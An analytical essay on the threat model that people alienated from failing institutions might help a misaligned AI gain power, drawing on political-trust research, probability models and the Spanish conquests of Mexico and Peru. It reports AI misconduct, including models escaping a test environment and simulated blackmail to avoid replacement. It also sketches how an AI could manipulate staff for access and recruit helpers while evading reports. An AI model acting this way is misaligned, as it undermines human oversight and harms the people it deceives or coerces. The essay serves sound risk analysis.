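# Failing human institutions as a source of human collaborators for misaligned AI

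## What the threat model claims

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If it tried to gain power, it might need people to act for it. According to one threat model (an account of who could cause a harm and how), it would find them among citizens who feel alienated from their own governments.

A misaligned AI might need different kinds of human help. If it needed one person with access to a building, perhaps the one that houses its servers, that person could be a contractor who thinks the errand is routine. If a court were about to rule on whether the AI's owners may switch it off, the AI would gain from having a thousand people defend its legal rights in public, but they would have to mean it, or at least appear to.

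Concern about AI systems acting on their own grew sharply in 2026. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes how OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July, reached the internet and entered the servers of the startup Hugging Face. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, objected that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax security. The models got in with stolen credentials, so the episode doesn't show whether people would willingly help an AI system do this.

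### Who counts as a helper

A human collaborator is a person whose actions advance a misaligned AI's aims, knowingly or not. An unwitting helper does not know that an AI or a harmful plan is behind the task. A paid helper acts mainly for money. A convinced helper knows who the work serves and wants it to succeed. These categories will overlap in practice. For example, someone can take the money and also enjoy hurting a government they despise.

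All three can be insiders, meaning people with authorised access to an organisation's secrets, systems or premises. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) consider a misaligned system at work inside the company that built it. They expect that employees could help it without realising, that a few might do so for a promised reward, and that others could advocate for it in good faith because they had come to believe it deserves moral consideration and therefore freedom. None of this requires a grievance against the state, since an employee who fully trusts parliament and the courts could still be fooled or bribed, or come to feel sorry for the AI.

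Alienation is at most one of several sources of helpers. It is most directly relevant to convinced helpers, though it might also lead some people to accept smaller bribes or make unwitting helpers less likely to report a strange request.

### Distrust, illegitimacy and alienation

"People have lost faith in their institutions" can mean at least three things.

Political trust is the expectation that a government or its officials will act competently and in one's interest. Institutional legitimacy is the belief among people subject to an institution that it has the right to rule and that they ought to obey it. Alienation is a lasting sense that the institutions one lives under are not one's own and that one owes them no loyalty.

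Distrust of a government, rejection of its right to govern, alienation from the state and willingness to act against it often occur separately. A voter may think the cabinet is corrupt but still pay her taxes and accept its right to govern until she can help vote it out at the next election. Someone living under a well-run military occupation may fully expect the occupiers to keep the water on and still think they have no right to be there. A person who stopped voting years ago, thinks the state belongs to other people and feels no duty towards it is alienated, but may never do anything about it.

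The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which is for current office-holders and what they deliver, from diffuse support, which is for the political system itself, including its institutions and principles. With the Watergate scandal fresh in mind, Easton (1975), in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president or another to distrust of all presidents. Easton remarked that the change in wording is small, but the change in attitude "can be traumatic for a system". The threat model depends on this loss of diffuse support. A poll showing that most people dislike the present government is weak evidence of such a loss. Opinions of the incumbents also strongly affect the usual measures of political trust, according to research by Citrin and Elkins quoted in Easton's article.

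*The Underlying Structure of Political Support* (Menzner and Schweizer, 2026) tested Easton's distinction between specific and diffuse support on a German panel that questioned the same people in up to 29 waves between 2016 and 2024. It used eight measures, ranging from satisfaction with the chancellor to opposition to dictatorship. Specific support fluctuated more than diffuse support, as Easton would have predicted, but the answers fitted one underlying scale rather than two. A fall in one measure tended to precede falls in the others, in no particular order, and there were only weak signs of the "reservoir of goodwill" that should protect a system from the failures of its governments. In Germany, at least, anger at a government seems to spread to attitudes towards the system, which makes the threat model somewhat more plausible than it would be on a strict reading of Easton.

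The same study found that the standard questions about diffuse support distinguish poorly among people whose support is very low, who are the people the threat model is about. Pollsters can estimate how many citizens are near the bottom of the scale, but they have much less evidence for telling which of them are merely fed up and which would act against the state.

### Five links

Put as a chain, the claim runs like this:

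1. Institutions fail the people who live under them.
2. Some of those people become alienated.
3. Some of the alienated are willing to help an outsider.
4. The AI finds them.
5. Their help changes the outcome.

The best evidence for the step from failure to alienation would come from following the same people over time, because a snapshot cannot show whether distrust changed anyone's loyalties or whether something else, such as a bad economy, soured people on everything at once. *Political distrust and preferences for regime type* (Kelly, 2025) comes fairly close. Across 83 countries, a lasting fall in political trust of one standard deviation went with a drop of about 11 points in support for democracy on a 100-point scale. Most of that drop took decades. Kelly also followed some 59,000 people in Britain and found that those whose trust in politicians fell became very slightly more supportive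 of a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections, by 0.03 points on a five-point scale for each point of trust lost on a seven-point scale.

Kelly's survey experiment in the United States, with about 4,800 respondents, provides stronger causal evidence. A short passage written to raise trust in politicians raised it by just under 0.4 points out of ten, and support for democracy rose by about 0.1. A passage written to lower trust failed to do so, possibly because Americans' trust was already low. The experiment therefore shows that restoring trust can slightly increase support for democracy, but it doesn't directly test the effect of losing trust.

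Even if accepted in full, these findings fall well short of showing alienation as defined above. A citizen who wants a strong leader may be intensely loyal to the nation and very unlikely to help any outsider. Kelly also discusses the political scientist Pippa Norris's idea of "critical citizens", who distrust politicians and respond by wanting more or better democracy. Kelly measured attitudes rather than actions because anti-democratic acts are very rare and hard to measure.

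That rarity makes willingness to help the hardest link to study. Suppose most convicted spies turned out to resent their governments. This would mean little without knowing how many people who never spied feel the same. Two quantities help. The base rate is how often an act occurs in the whole population that could commit it. The attributable share is the fraction of collaborators who would not have helped had they not been alienated. If a fraction $a$ of people is alienated, alienated people help at rate $p_1$ and everyone else at rate $p_0$, and if alienation causes the whole of that difference, then

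$$\text{attributable share} = \frac{a\,(p_1 - p_0)}{a\,p_1 + (1-a)\,p_0}$$

A hypothetical example shows why this matters. In a population of one million, 20 percent are alienated, and 3 in 10,000 of them are willing to help, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the rest. That gives 60 alienated helpers and 80 others. Alienation triples the rate of willingness, but it accounts for only 40 of the 140 helpers, or 29 percent, because 20 of the alienated helpers would have been willing anyway. If alienation doubled to 40 percent of the population, the number of helpers would rise to just 180. If an AI needed one accomplice among 200 people with building passes, that doubling would raise the chance that at least one was willing from just under 3 percent to about 3.5 percent.

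If alienated people are fifty times as likely to help as the rest, the attributable share rises to about 91 percent, and doubling alienation nearly doubles the number of helpers. The argument depends heavily on that ratio, which trust surveys don't measure.

Alienation from the state does not necessarily make people friendlier to AI, and could make them more hostile to it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and businesses depend on the AI industry, and a resistance movement of people who have experienced AI mainly through losing work and autonomy. The scenario is speculative, but it puts the most aggrieved citizens on the anti-AI side and the comfortable ones on the other. If Jedlička is right about who would join each side, failing institutions could leave an AI with fewer supporters.

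To judge whether an AI could find willing people, we would want to know how many people recruiters contacted, how many agreed, and how many ignored or reported the contact. A population can contain many sympathisers whom recruiters never identify, but recruiters need to do very little searching when people volunteer.

Whether the help changes the outcome depends on what would have happened without it. One person opening a door might be decisive, while a thousand people defending the AI in public might make no difference if the court would have ruled the same way anyway. If the AI could as easily have hired or deceived someone else, the alienated volunteer only saved it some trouble. Failing institutions add to the danger by this route only if all five links hold, but even if one breaks, the AI could still get helpers through money or deception.

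### Two neighbouring claims

In this threat model, people work for a misaligned AI, and their cooperation is valuable because the AI lacks something they have. A different threat, easily confused with this one, is that people will use an obedient AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups*, a report summary on the forum LessWrong, describes that threat. Rulers today, including dictators, depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate, and AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them all.

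The boundary between a human takeover and an AI takeover can blur. Commenters on the summary discuss a leader who stages a coup with AI help and believes he is in charge, while the AI systems keep him in place only as long as he is convenient. Under the definitions used here, which depend on whose goals a person's actions advance, he is an unwitting helper of the AI systems. His followers might be alienated citizens who think they are backing a human leader.

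Other writers expect people to lose influence gradually, without any AI seeking it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and even prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful say over civilisation's direction. One way this could happen is that people delegate one decision after another until nobody has a realistic way to take back control. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules. Jedlička objects that such scenarios show a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. These scenarios also don't need collaborators. If no AI is seeking power, a hospital manager who lets software set the staff rota is not helping one to gain it.

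Weak institutions could make this gradual loss worse, for instance by failing to maintain human oversight. That would be a good reason to repair them, but not evidence that alienated people will help a misaligned AI.

### Indirect evidence

No study observes the whole chain, from a failing institution to an outcome changed by an AI's human helpers. The evidence is indirect, and each kind covers only some of the links. Histories of conquest and military occupation cover cases in which outsiders found local allies and historians know who won. Files on spies, leakers and other insiders record motives, but mostly those of people who were caught.

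Wars also produce deserters, who leave one side without joining the other, and defectors, who leave to serve the other side. An alienated soldier who goes home weakens the army he left, but he does not work for the enemy. The threat model depends on defection, so figures that combine the two groups will overstate how many people might help a misaligned AI.

Surveys measure trust in governments and in AI across whole populations, but provide little evidence about rare acts. Experiments on persuasion and compliance can isolate causes, though they usually involve low stakes and willing volunteers. The closest cases are recent and involve strangers whom states or AI agents have hired online, and people who have taken an AI system's side. These cases have the kind of recruiter or the kind of loyalty that the threat model describes, but there are few of them, and hardly any include a count of the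 people who refused.

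## Why a misaligned AI might need people, and who might help

A misaligned AI would need human help only for things it could not do itself. An AI system in a data centre can already write, plan and send messages, but it can't enter or legally own a building.

The argument applies even to AI systems that are only as able as skilled professionals. Suppose hundreds of millions of copies ran at once and worked together. People could still switch off the servers if they knew which ones to switch off and controlled the buildings. The copies would therefore gain a lot from computing power that their developers did not control, and a human ally could lawfully hold it for them.

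### What people can supply

A misaligned AI would most plainly need people for physical work. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. They discuss when AI systems could run the mines, power stations and chip factories they depend on without any people. Lee points out that the necessary work happens all over the world. If a resource comes from one mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the part that machines can't. Much of the work also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the settings that keep a particular machine in a Taiwanese chip plant running. A few thousand devoted followers in one city could not supply this labour or knowledge.

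Access is scarcer than labour, because an AI company may have only a handful of employees who can loosen the restrictions on a system, and outside sympathisers can't replace them, however many there are. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore concentrate on the developer's own staff, whom a misaligned system would deal with every working day. They describe a slow scenario in which the system does useful safety research, earns a good reputation, and then presents its requests for wider access as a way to speed up that research, so the researchers who agree believe they are making AI safer.

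An AI would currently have to use a person's legal standing to sign a lease, own a company or go to court. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, considers giving AI agents their own corporations, called "A-corps". A misaligned AI might use its corporation to build up resources before turning on people. The paper argues that misaligned agents would want resources anyway and would otherwise acquire them in less visible ways, whereas a court can confiscate a corporation's assets and dissolve it. If so, legal recognition would make an AI less dependent on human fronts and its property easier to find.

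An AI would probably need people's help least with getting money, since it could earn or steal its own, though it might still need a person to open a bank account.

Political cover means having officials, judges, journalists or voters who argue for leaving the AI alone. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, describes a hypothetical case in which a busy politician's AI adviser, which has repeatedly been right, reports that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. A think-tank report, a remark from the chief of staff and many emails from constituents seem to confirm it, but all of them trace back to the same AI. The politician has no grievance against the state and trusts the adviser with the best record. Whole governments might provide cover too. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with Patel, the AI researcher Carl Shulman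 suggested that an AI could bargain with human factions and with states that had fallen behind in AI, and that the more it strengthened its allies, the fewer of them it would need.

### Who might provide it

Dassanayake and colleagues divide manipulation into deception, persuasion and changes to a person's incentives. An AI can gain unwitting helpers by deceiving people with false statements or omissions, convinced helpers by persuading them, and paid helpers by promising rewards. But incentives also include threats, and a person who helps because of blackmail is neither convinced nor paid. The paper cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4, in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement.

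Institutions matter even when an AI coerces people who have no sympathy for it. An employee who expects a fair hearing from her employer and the police can report the AI's threat. If she expects to lose her job whatever she does, she has less reason to come forward.

Convinced helpers could have different reasons. Some would share the AI's goals, or at least prefer its rule to that of their current government. A few people think AI should be humanity's successor and would need no persuading. Others might care little about the AI's goals but be attached to the AI itself as a friend, partner or longtime adviser. Alienation from the state is an obvious source of the first kind of support. Personal attachment to the AI seems to have more to do with loneliness, which also exists in well-governed countries.

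According to Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*, a paper for the UK's 2023 AI summit named terrorists and "AI sympathizers" among the people who might help an AI escape human control by giving it the goal of self-preservation.

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, define "collaborationist" precisely. They model a contest between people who want to stop AI from replacing humans and a movement that wants the replacement to go ahead. That movement consists of companies and their backers, not a misaligned AI, but much of the reasoning applies to both.

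In the model, the human side has split into $m$ parts and its opponents into $n$ parts, and the opponents are $s$ times as strong overall. The two sides fight a series of battles until one of them has lost all its ground. In the simplest version, the human side's chance of winning the whole contest is

$$q(m) = \frac{1-(sm/n)^m}{1-(sm/n)^{m+n}}$$

or $m/(m+n)$ when $sm = n$. Against a strong enough opponent, unity is always best. If the opponents are five times as strong but have split into ten parts, for example, a united human side wins half the time, while one split in two wins only 17 percent of the time.

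Unity has a price, however. Each member must pay a cost $c$ now, and if the side wins, each receives a benefit $b$ in every later period, which members discount at a rate $r$. A member will refuse to join a merger from $m_0$ parts into $m_1$ parts if

$$\frac{b}{c\,(e^r-1)}\,\bigl[q(m_1)-q(m_0)\bigr] < 1$$

In the example, uniting raises the chance of victory by 33 percentage points, so a member benefits from it only if victory would be worth at least three times what they give up to unite.

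Park and Tegmark call people who refuse to unite myopic if they discount the future heavily, and naive if they underestimate what they would lose in a defeat. Defeatists think the opponent is too strong for unity to help, and complacent people think it is too weak for unity to be necessary. A collaborationist has a negative $b$, meaning he expects to be better off if his own side loses, so he would refuse to unite even if it required no sacrifice.

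In this model, alienation reduces $b$. Victory over the AI is worth less to you if it means more years under a government you think belongs to other people. But $b$ has to fall below zero before anyone becomes a collaborationist, and people stop contributing well before that. So the model gives some reason to expect that failing institutions would produce many more bystanders than collaborators. Even the collaborationists in the model only withhold their support; they don't work for the AI.

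The assumption that any single member can veto the merger probably makes collaborationists look more powerful than they are, because it means one is enough to keep the human side divided. Real coalitions usually go ahead without the holdouts.

### Institutions that were weak already

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) is mainly about the gradual loss of human influence, but it also explains why states need their citizens' cooperation. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems can't run without human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is more important, and easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't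 depend on human labour and thought.

AI could remove this dependence. For over a century, about 60 percent of GDP in the United States has gone to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, that money would no longer go mainly to workers, and governments would come to rely on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The losses would also reinforce each other, as companies that profited from AI used their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

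They observe that even basic government work, such as keeping order and collecting taxes, relies on most people complying voluntarily most of the time, and that police, soldiers and officials can use their own judgement and sometimes refuse orders. A government that wanted its citizens' help against a misaligned AI would depend on the same willingness to cooperate, and would find less of it if it had lost its legitimacy.

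Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, though they say this alignment is incomplete and do not claim that the institutions are just. Sahoo (2026) extends this argument in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, treating governments' habit of attending to visible crises over hidden structural risks as more than a failure of attention: it is one of the mechanisms by which people lose control. In both accounts, the serious damage comes after societies have begun to depend on AI.

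Institutional failure could also come first. If schools, news media and legislatures were already serving the public badly, people would have more reason to turn to AI, and a poorly informed public would be slower to notice what it was giving up. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Listing the troubles of American schools, newspapers and government doesn't show that they make anyone more dependent on AI. A fair test would be to check whether people in worse-governed places hand more decisions over to AI than similar people elsewhere.

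*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical forum post, guesses that the gradual scenario is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also objects that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be very good. The order of events still matters in the scenarios the post considers more likely, because if institutions failed before AI systems became capable, a misaligned AI would find a population of alienated people already there.

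### Three effects of low legitimacy

A population whose institutions are failing could help a misaligned AI in three ways: more people might be willing to work for it, fewer of the others might report something suspicious, and fewer people might believe warnings from the authorities.

The threat model is mainly about willingness, but the other two effects could influence many more people because they don't require anyone to want the AI to succeed. For example, a warehouse manager might get an odd request from a customer he has never met. He may have no intention of helping anyone seize power, but if he thinks the police are useless or will make trouble for him, he may decide the request is none of his business. He can stay silent without taking the risk that a willing helper has to take.

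Disbelief in warnings would mostly add unwitting helpers. If a government announced that a company was a front for an AI system, citizens who expected the government to lie might keep working there. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* raises a further problem, that an official who relies on an AI to sort and summarise information may never see a correction. That problem would also arise under a trusted government.

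Low legitimacy might sometimes help the defenders too. An engineer who distrusts her employer may be quicker to tell a journalist that its AI is misbehaving. And if an AI had won over the officials who vouched for its safety, a public that doubted official statements would be better protected than a trusting one.

No good measurements exist of how institutional failure affects reporting or belief in warnings when AI systems are involved. Both effects are reasonable inferences from how much governments depend on voluntary cooperation, but their size is unknown.

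### A worked example

The effect on willingness is easier to put into numbers. Suppose an AI approaches $N = 10{,}000$ people, who agree to help at the same invented rates as in the earlier example: $p_1$ is 3 in 10,000 for alienated people and $p_0$ is 1 in 10,000 for everyone else. If a fraction $a$ of the people are alienated, the expected number of helpers is

$$\lambda = N\,[a\,p_1 + (1-a)\,p_0]$$

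With 20 percent alienated this comes to 1.4 helpers, and with 40 percent to 1.8. The actual number could turn out higher or lower. When many people each have a small and independent chance of agreeing, the total closely follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of getting at least $k$ helpers is

$$P(\text{at least } k) \approx 1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\lambda^j}{j!}$$

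For a single helper, this reduces to $1 - e^{-\lambda}$. The last row of the table gives the attributable share, calculated with the same formula as before.

| | 20% alienated | 40% alienated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected helpers | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Chance of at least one | 75% | 83% |
| Chance of at least five | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Attributable share | 29% | 44% |

If the AI needs one helper, doubling the alienated share makes only a modest difference, because it would probably have found someone anyway. If it needs five, doubling the share makes it about two and a half times as likely to find them. At a larger scale, with 100,000 approaches, doubling the share raises the chance of finding at least twenty helpers from about 8 percent to about 35 percent. So legitimacy matters more when an AI needs many helpers, especially if it needs more than it could normally expect to find.

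Although the attributable share rises to 44 percent, restoring everyone's faith in government would cut the AI's chance of finding at least one helper by less than that. With nobody alienated, the expected number of helpers would be 1, and the chance of at least one would still be 63 percent.

An AI could also make up for a loyal population by approaching more people. If 20 percent of people were alienated, it would need about 12,900 approaches instead of 10,000 to get an expected 1.8 helpers. Sending another 2,900 messages is fairly easy for a computer program, unless each message risks exposure.

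Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time and its search ends when someone reports it. If each person it approaches has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, its chance of finding a helper first is 12 percent when 20 percent of people are alienated, and 15 percent when 40 percent are. If alienated people are only a third as likely to report it as the rest, those chances become 14 and 20 percent. Doubling alienation then adds about twice as many percentage points as it does when everyone is equally likely to report. These figures are also hypothetical, and they assume that the authorities act on the first report, which a failing institution might not do.

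The example also assumes that the AI approaches people at random. If it could tell who was alienated and approached only them, it could expect 3 helpers from 10,000 approaches, with a 95 percent chance of at least one and an 18 percent chance of at least five. In a country of millions, it wouldn't matter much whether 20 or 40 percent of people were alienated, since either share would give the AI more than enough people to approach. The share would matter more in a small group, such as the staff of one AI company, where there might be only a few alienated people and none with the right access.

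The assumption most likely to fail is that people decide independently. They talk to each other, read the same news and may all receive a similar appeal. Suppose a scandal or rumour can shift everyone at once, so that the expected number of helpers is 2.6 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The average is still 1.4. The chance of at least one helper falls from 75 to 55 percent, but the chance of at least five rises from 1.4 to about 6 percent. That is a bigger increase than doubling the alienated share produced. If an AI needs many helpers at once, a sudden crisis of confidence could therefore be more dangerous than a steady level of discontent.

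### How long the need for people might last

All of this would matter much less if AI systems could soon do without people. *AI-enabled coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, supports this objection, although it is about human leaders who use AI to seize power. AI workers could replace soldiers and officials, keep an economy going through a general strike, and develop weapons without human staff who might expose the project. A new ruler could even use AI to replace the supporters who had helped him take power. A post presenting *AI-enabled coups* describes the threat models for this kind of coup and for a takeover by AI itself as "pretty similar", and if AI can replace a dictator's followers, it can presumably replace a misaligned AI's human collaborators too.

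On this view, an AI's need for collaborators is temporary, and it could end well before machines can do every human job. The report notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An AI that controlled a few automated units might be able to do the same while most of the army was still human.

An AI might not have to recruit anyone, even at the start. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt described a "sudden robot coup", in which the United States and China each build a vast robot army for fear of the other, and then the robots take over. The many people who built the robots would have helped unwittingly, thinking they were defending their countries. High trust in government could even make this easier, since a trusted government could more readily win support for such an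 army.

Even if AI eventually replaces people, the period before then may decide the outcome. *AI-enabled coups* itself grants that full automation "won't happen overnight". In the meantime, people will still decide which systems to connect to weapons, who may shut an AI down and how closely to check its work. Large server farms are also easy to identify, so an AI that revealed itself early would be vulnerable. A few well-placed people might help it survive until it no longer needed them.

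Whether a misaligned AI would need human collaborators depends largely on whether it could safely wait. A patient AI could behave well until people had built everything it wanted. But before then, its developers might replace it with a newer model that had different goals, or learn how to detect misalignment. An AI that expected either would have a reason to act while it still needed human help, even though it would be less likely to succeed.

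Estimates of how long the period will last differ widely. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, gives a median of fifty, and allows a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Lee's caution comes partly from reporting on delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years ago and still haven't spread everywhere. Cotra replies that the main limit on robots is probably their software rather than their hardware, and that AI is improving quickly.

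AI could direct human workers much sooner than robots could replace them. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes unskilled workers doing construction tasks while a superintelligent AI coaches them over their phones. Lee agrees that an AI could direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could take their place. But he doubts that people would put up with it, and thinks the AI would need tens of millions of them.

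The importance of willing helpers depends on how many people an AI needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions. No AI could recruit that many convinced helpers, so if it took power now it would depend on ordinary workers continuing to turn up at power stations and chip plants out of habit, for wages or from fear. Cotra argues that if the requirement fell to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" would become very important. At the invented rates in the worked example, with 20 percent alienated, the world's roughly five billion working-age people would include about 700,000 willing helpers. That is far short of tens of millions but hundreds of times more than a thousand. However, few of them would live near the right mine or know how to run a chip plant. Cotra would like someone to map how many people AI systems still depend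 on and track the number as it shrinks.

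## Conquest with local allies

In the early sixteenth century, three small expeditions from Spain and Portugal won territory that they could not have taken with their own soldiers alone. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued from these cases that a fairly weak AI could take over the world more easily than people tend to assume.

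Local allies were essential to all three conquests. Kokotajlo puts the forces in the final assault on Tenochtitlan at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards therefore made up about 1 percent of the army that took the city, and a 2007 HistoryNet article gives nearly the same share. In Peru, Pizarro took the emperor hostage, gave orders through him, killed him and then allied with some of the Inca generals. The Spaniards later ruled through a puppet, Manco Inca, who escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital.

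Kokotajlo thinks better weapons and ships explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them all his equipment and gone home. He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of such encounters and the people they met had none. He suggests imagining an AI takeover as a war of humans against "humans-with-AI-advisers", which the second group wins. By the end of that war, the advisers are the real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down those who don't.

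In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, and people rally to whichever ruler they expect others to accept. He says he is not a historian, but historians broadly agree with him that allies were important. They disagree about whose plans the alliances served.

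### Why Tlaxcala changed sides

The historian Matthew Restall calls it a myth that Cortés and 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire, as the archaeologist David Carballo recounts in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent confederacy east of Tenochtitlan. Tlaxcala nearly destroyed the expedition before allying with it, and then supplied tens of thousands of warriors, as well as food and a place to retreat to.

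In *Xicotencatl*, Hassig explains the change largely through Tlaxcala's internal politics. Four kings ruled the confederacy together, and the two strongest, Maxixcatl and Xicotencatl the Elder, were rivals. Xicotencatl the Elder's son, Xicotencatl the Younger, commanded the army. The Spaniards approached with Totonacs from the coast, who, as far as the Tlaxcalans knew, still paid tribute to the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans placed a small party in the Spaniards' path, perhaps as a test, and the Spaniards attacked it.

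After several days of fighting, about 50 of Cortés's 300 men were dead, every horse was wounded, and many survivors wanted to go back to the coast. HistoryNet estimates that the expedition's porters could have carried enough ammunition for only seven to twelve hours of hard combat.

The Tlaxcalans were winning against the Spanish, but with heavy losses, and they had seen Spanish guns and crossbows break a line of infantry. Armies in central Mexico usually won by breaking through the enemy's front, which was very difficult when both sides had the same weapons. A few Spaniards could open a gap for a large Tlaxcalan army to attack through. Tlaxcala badly needed this advantage. It had been at war with the Aztecs for nearly sixty years, its allies had fallen or changed sides, and it was perhaps no more than two decades from a defeat that killing Cortés would not have prevented.

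Maxixcatl also stood to gain if his rival's son, Xicotencatl the Younger, failed. The council ordered Xicotencatl four times to stop fighting, then told the army not to obey him. He gave up only when Maxixcatl's troops and those of a neighbouring ally had left the field.

Hassig credits Tlaxcala with much of the initiative that Kokotajlo credits to the Spaniards. Cortés next went to Cholula, which was not on the way to Tenochtitlan. The Spaniards massacred the city's nobles there and later claimed to have uncovered a plot with the Aztecs. Hassig finds no evidence for the plot and thinks the Tlaxcalans probably prompted the attack. Cholula had gone over to the Aztecs a year or two before, which had especially weakened Maxixcatl, whose family had ties there. The massacre tested the Spaniards' loyalty to Tlaxcala and put a friendlier ruler on the throne of a city one day's march away.

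Historians also dispute the capture of the emperor Moctezuma, the best-known example of Spanish cunning. Kokotajlo follows the traditional story, in which Cortés took Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled through him. According to *The Aztec Empire*, a student paper by Gardiner on Aztec strategy, Restall argues that Moctezuma was in effect detaining the Spaniards for most of those months.

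If Hassig is right, an outsider can find allies without exceptional diplomacy by offering a useful weapon to people who are already at war. An AI with something similar to offer might need less persuasive skill than Kokotajlo's explanation implies. But the same evidence shows how much the Spaniards depended on their hosts, since the Tlaxcalans could have kept fighting and ended the expedition before it reached Tenochtitlan.

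### Which cities stayed loyal

Resentment of Aztec rule better explains why some of the empire's subjects allied with Cortés than why Tlaxcala did, because Tlaxcala had never been part of the empire. The Totonac city of Cempoala, an early ally of Cortés, resented Aztec domination. But many subject cities stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, others tried to remain neutral, and some joined Cortés and later left him.

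Gardiner's explanation is that the Aztecs put few resources into ruling. They left local rulers and customs in place, collected tribute, and threatened to destroy any city that rebelled. Cities near the capital also got a share of the plunder, luxury goods for their warriors, and access to the largest market in the region. The Aztecs did little to make the subject peoples feel that the empire was theirs. In David Easton's terms, the empire had much specific support, which depended on what it delivered, but little diffuse support, or attachment to the empire itself. A local ruler who valued the gifts or feared the army had good reason to stay loyal while Tenochtitlan looked unbeatable, whatever he thought of its right to rule.

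Local rivalries mattered too. Texcoco was hardly an oppressed province, since it was one of the three cities that had founded the empire, but its leaders split. Its king, Coanacoch, stayed in Tenochtitlan with his troops, while his rival Ixtlilxochitl joined Cortés and might have lost the city without Spanish support.

The timing of the defections suggests that expected gain and fear were strong motives. Gardiner cites modern estimates that the empire could once have raised 250,000 to 500,000 men in an emergency. After Moctezuma's captivity and a Spanish massacre at a religious festival in 1520, the number fell to about 43,000. In 1521, with the Spaniards advancing again, Xochimilco and other lake cities changed sides. Their warriors arrived by canoe as if to help, accepted weapons and chocolate from the defenders, and then attacked them. The cities' boats later helped cut off the capital's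 food and water.

Allies left Cortés just as readily. On 30 June 1521 the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards in battle, and many of his native allies went home. Hassig notes that they suffered no consequences, and that support in the region normally rose and fell with the fighting. The burden of Aztec tribute can't have changed much in those weeks, but the likely winner had changed. Resentment may have made some cities willing to consider leaving the Aztecs, but the timing seems to have depended on the course of the war.

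The surviving evidence makes it hard to be more exact about motives. The only first-hand accounts are Spanish, and their writers hoped for rewards from the crown. Gardiner relies on the Florentine Codex, which Nahuatl-speaking scholars compiled under a Franciscan friar in the decades after the conquest. The codex attributes commoners' revolts after Cholula to terror, whereas Gardiner thinks the commoners saw an opportunity. Restall regards the codex's account of the war as the view of one district, Tlatelolco, that was highly critical of Moctezuma.

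### Disease and disorder

Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with a second Spanish expedition and killed people on every side. Readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that he had underrated disease, and he added a caveat that small forces can conquer large territories "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew the caveat, saying he had since read three very long histories and that his original claims were correct. He did not explain there what had changed his mind.

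The order of events in Mexico partly supports him. Tlaxcala made its alliance in September 1519, before the smallpox epidemic, so disease cannot explain the most important alliance of the war. The epidemic later hurt Cortés's coalition as well as the Aztecs. It killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, and Maxixcatl, the Spaniards' strongest supporter in Tlaxcala, whose heir was a boy of twelve or thirteen. Gardiner thinks that disease and weapons did most of their damage by destroying the belief that Aztec power was unassailable, and that neither would have been enough to defeat a united enemy.

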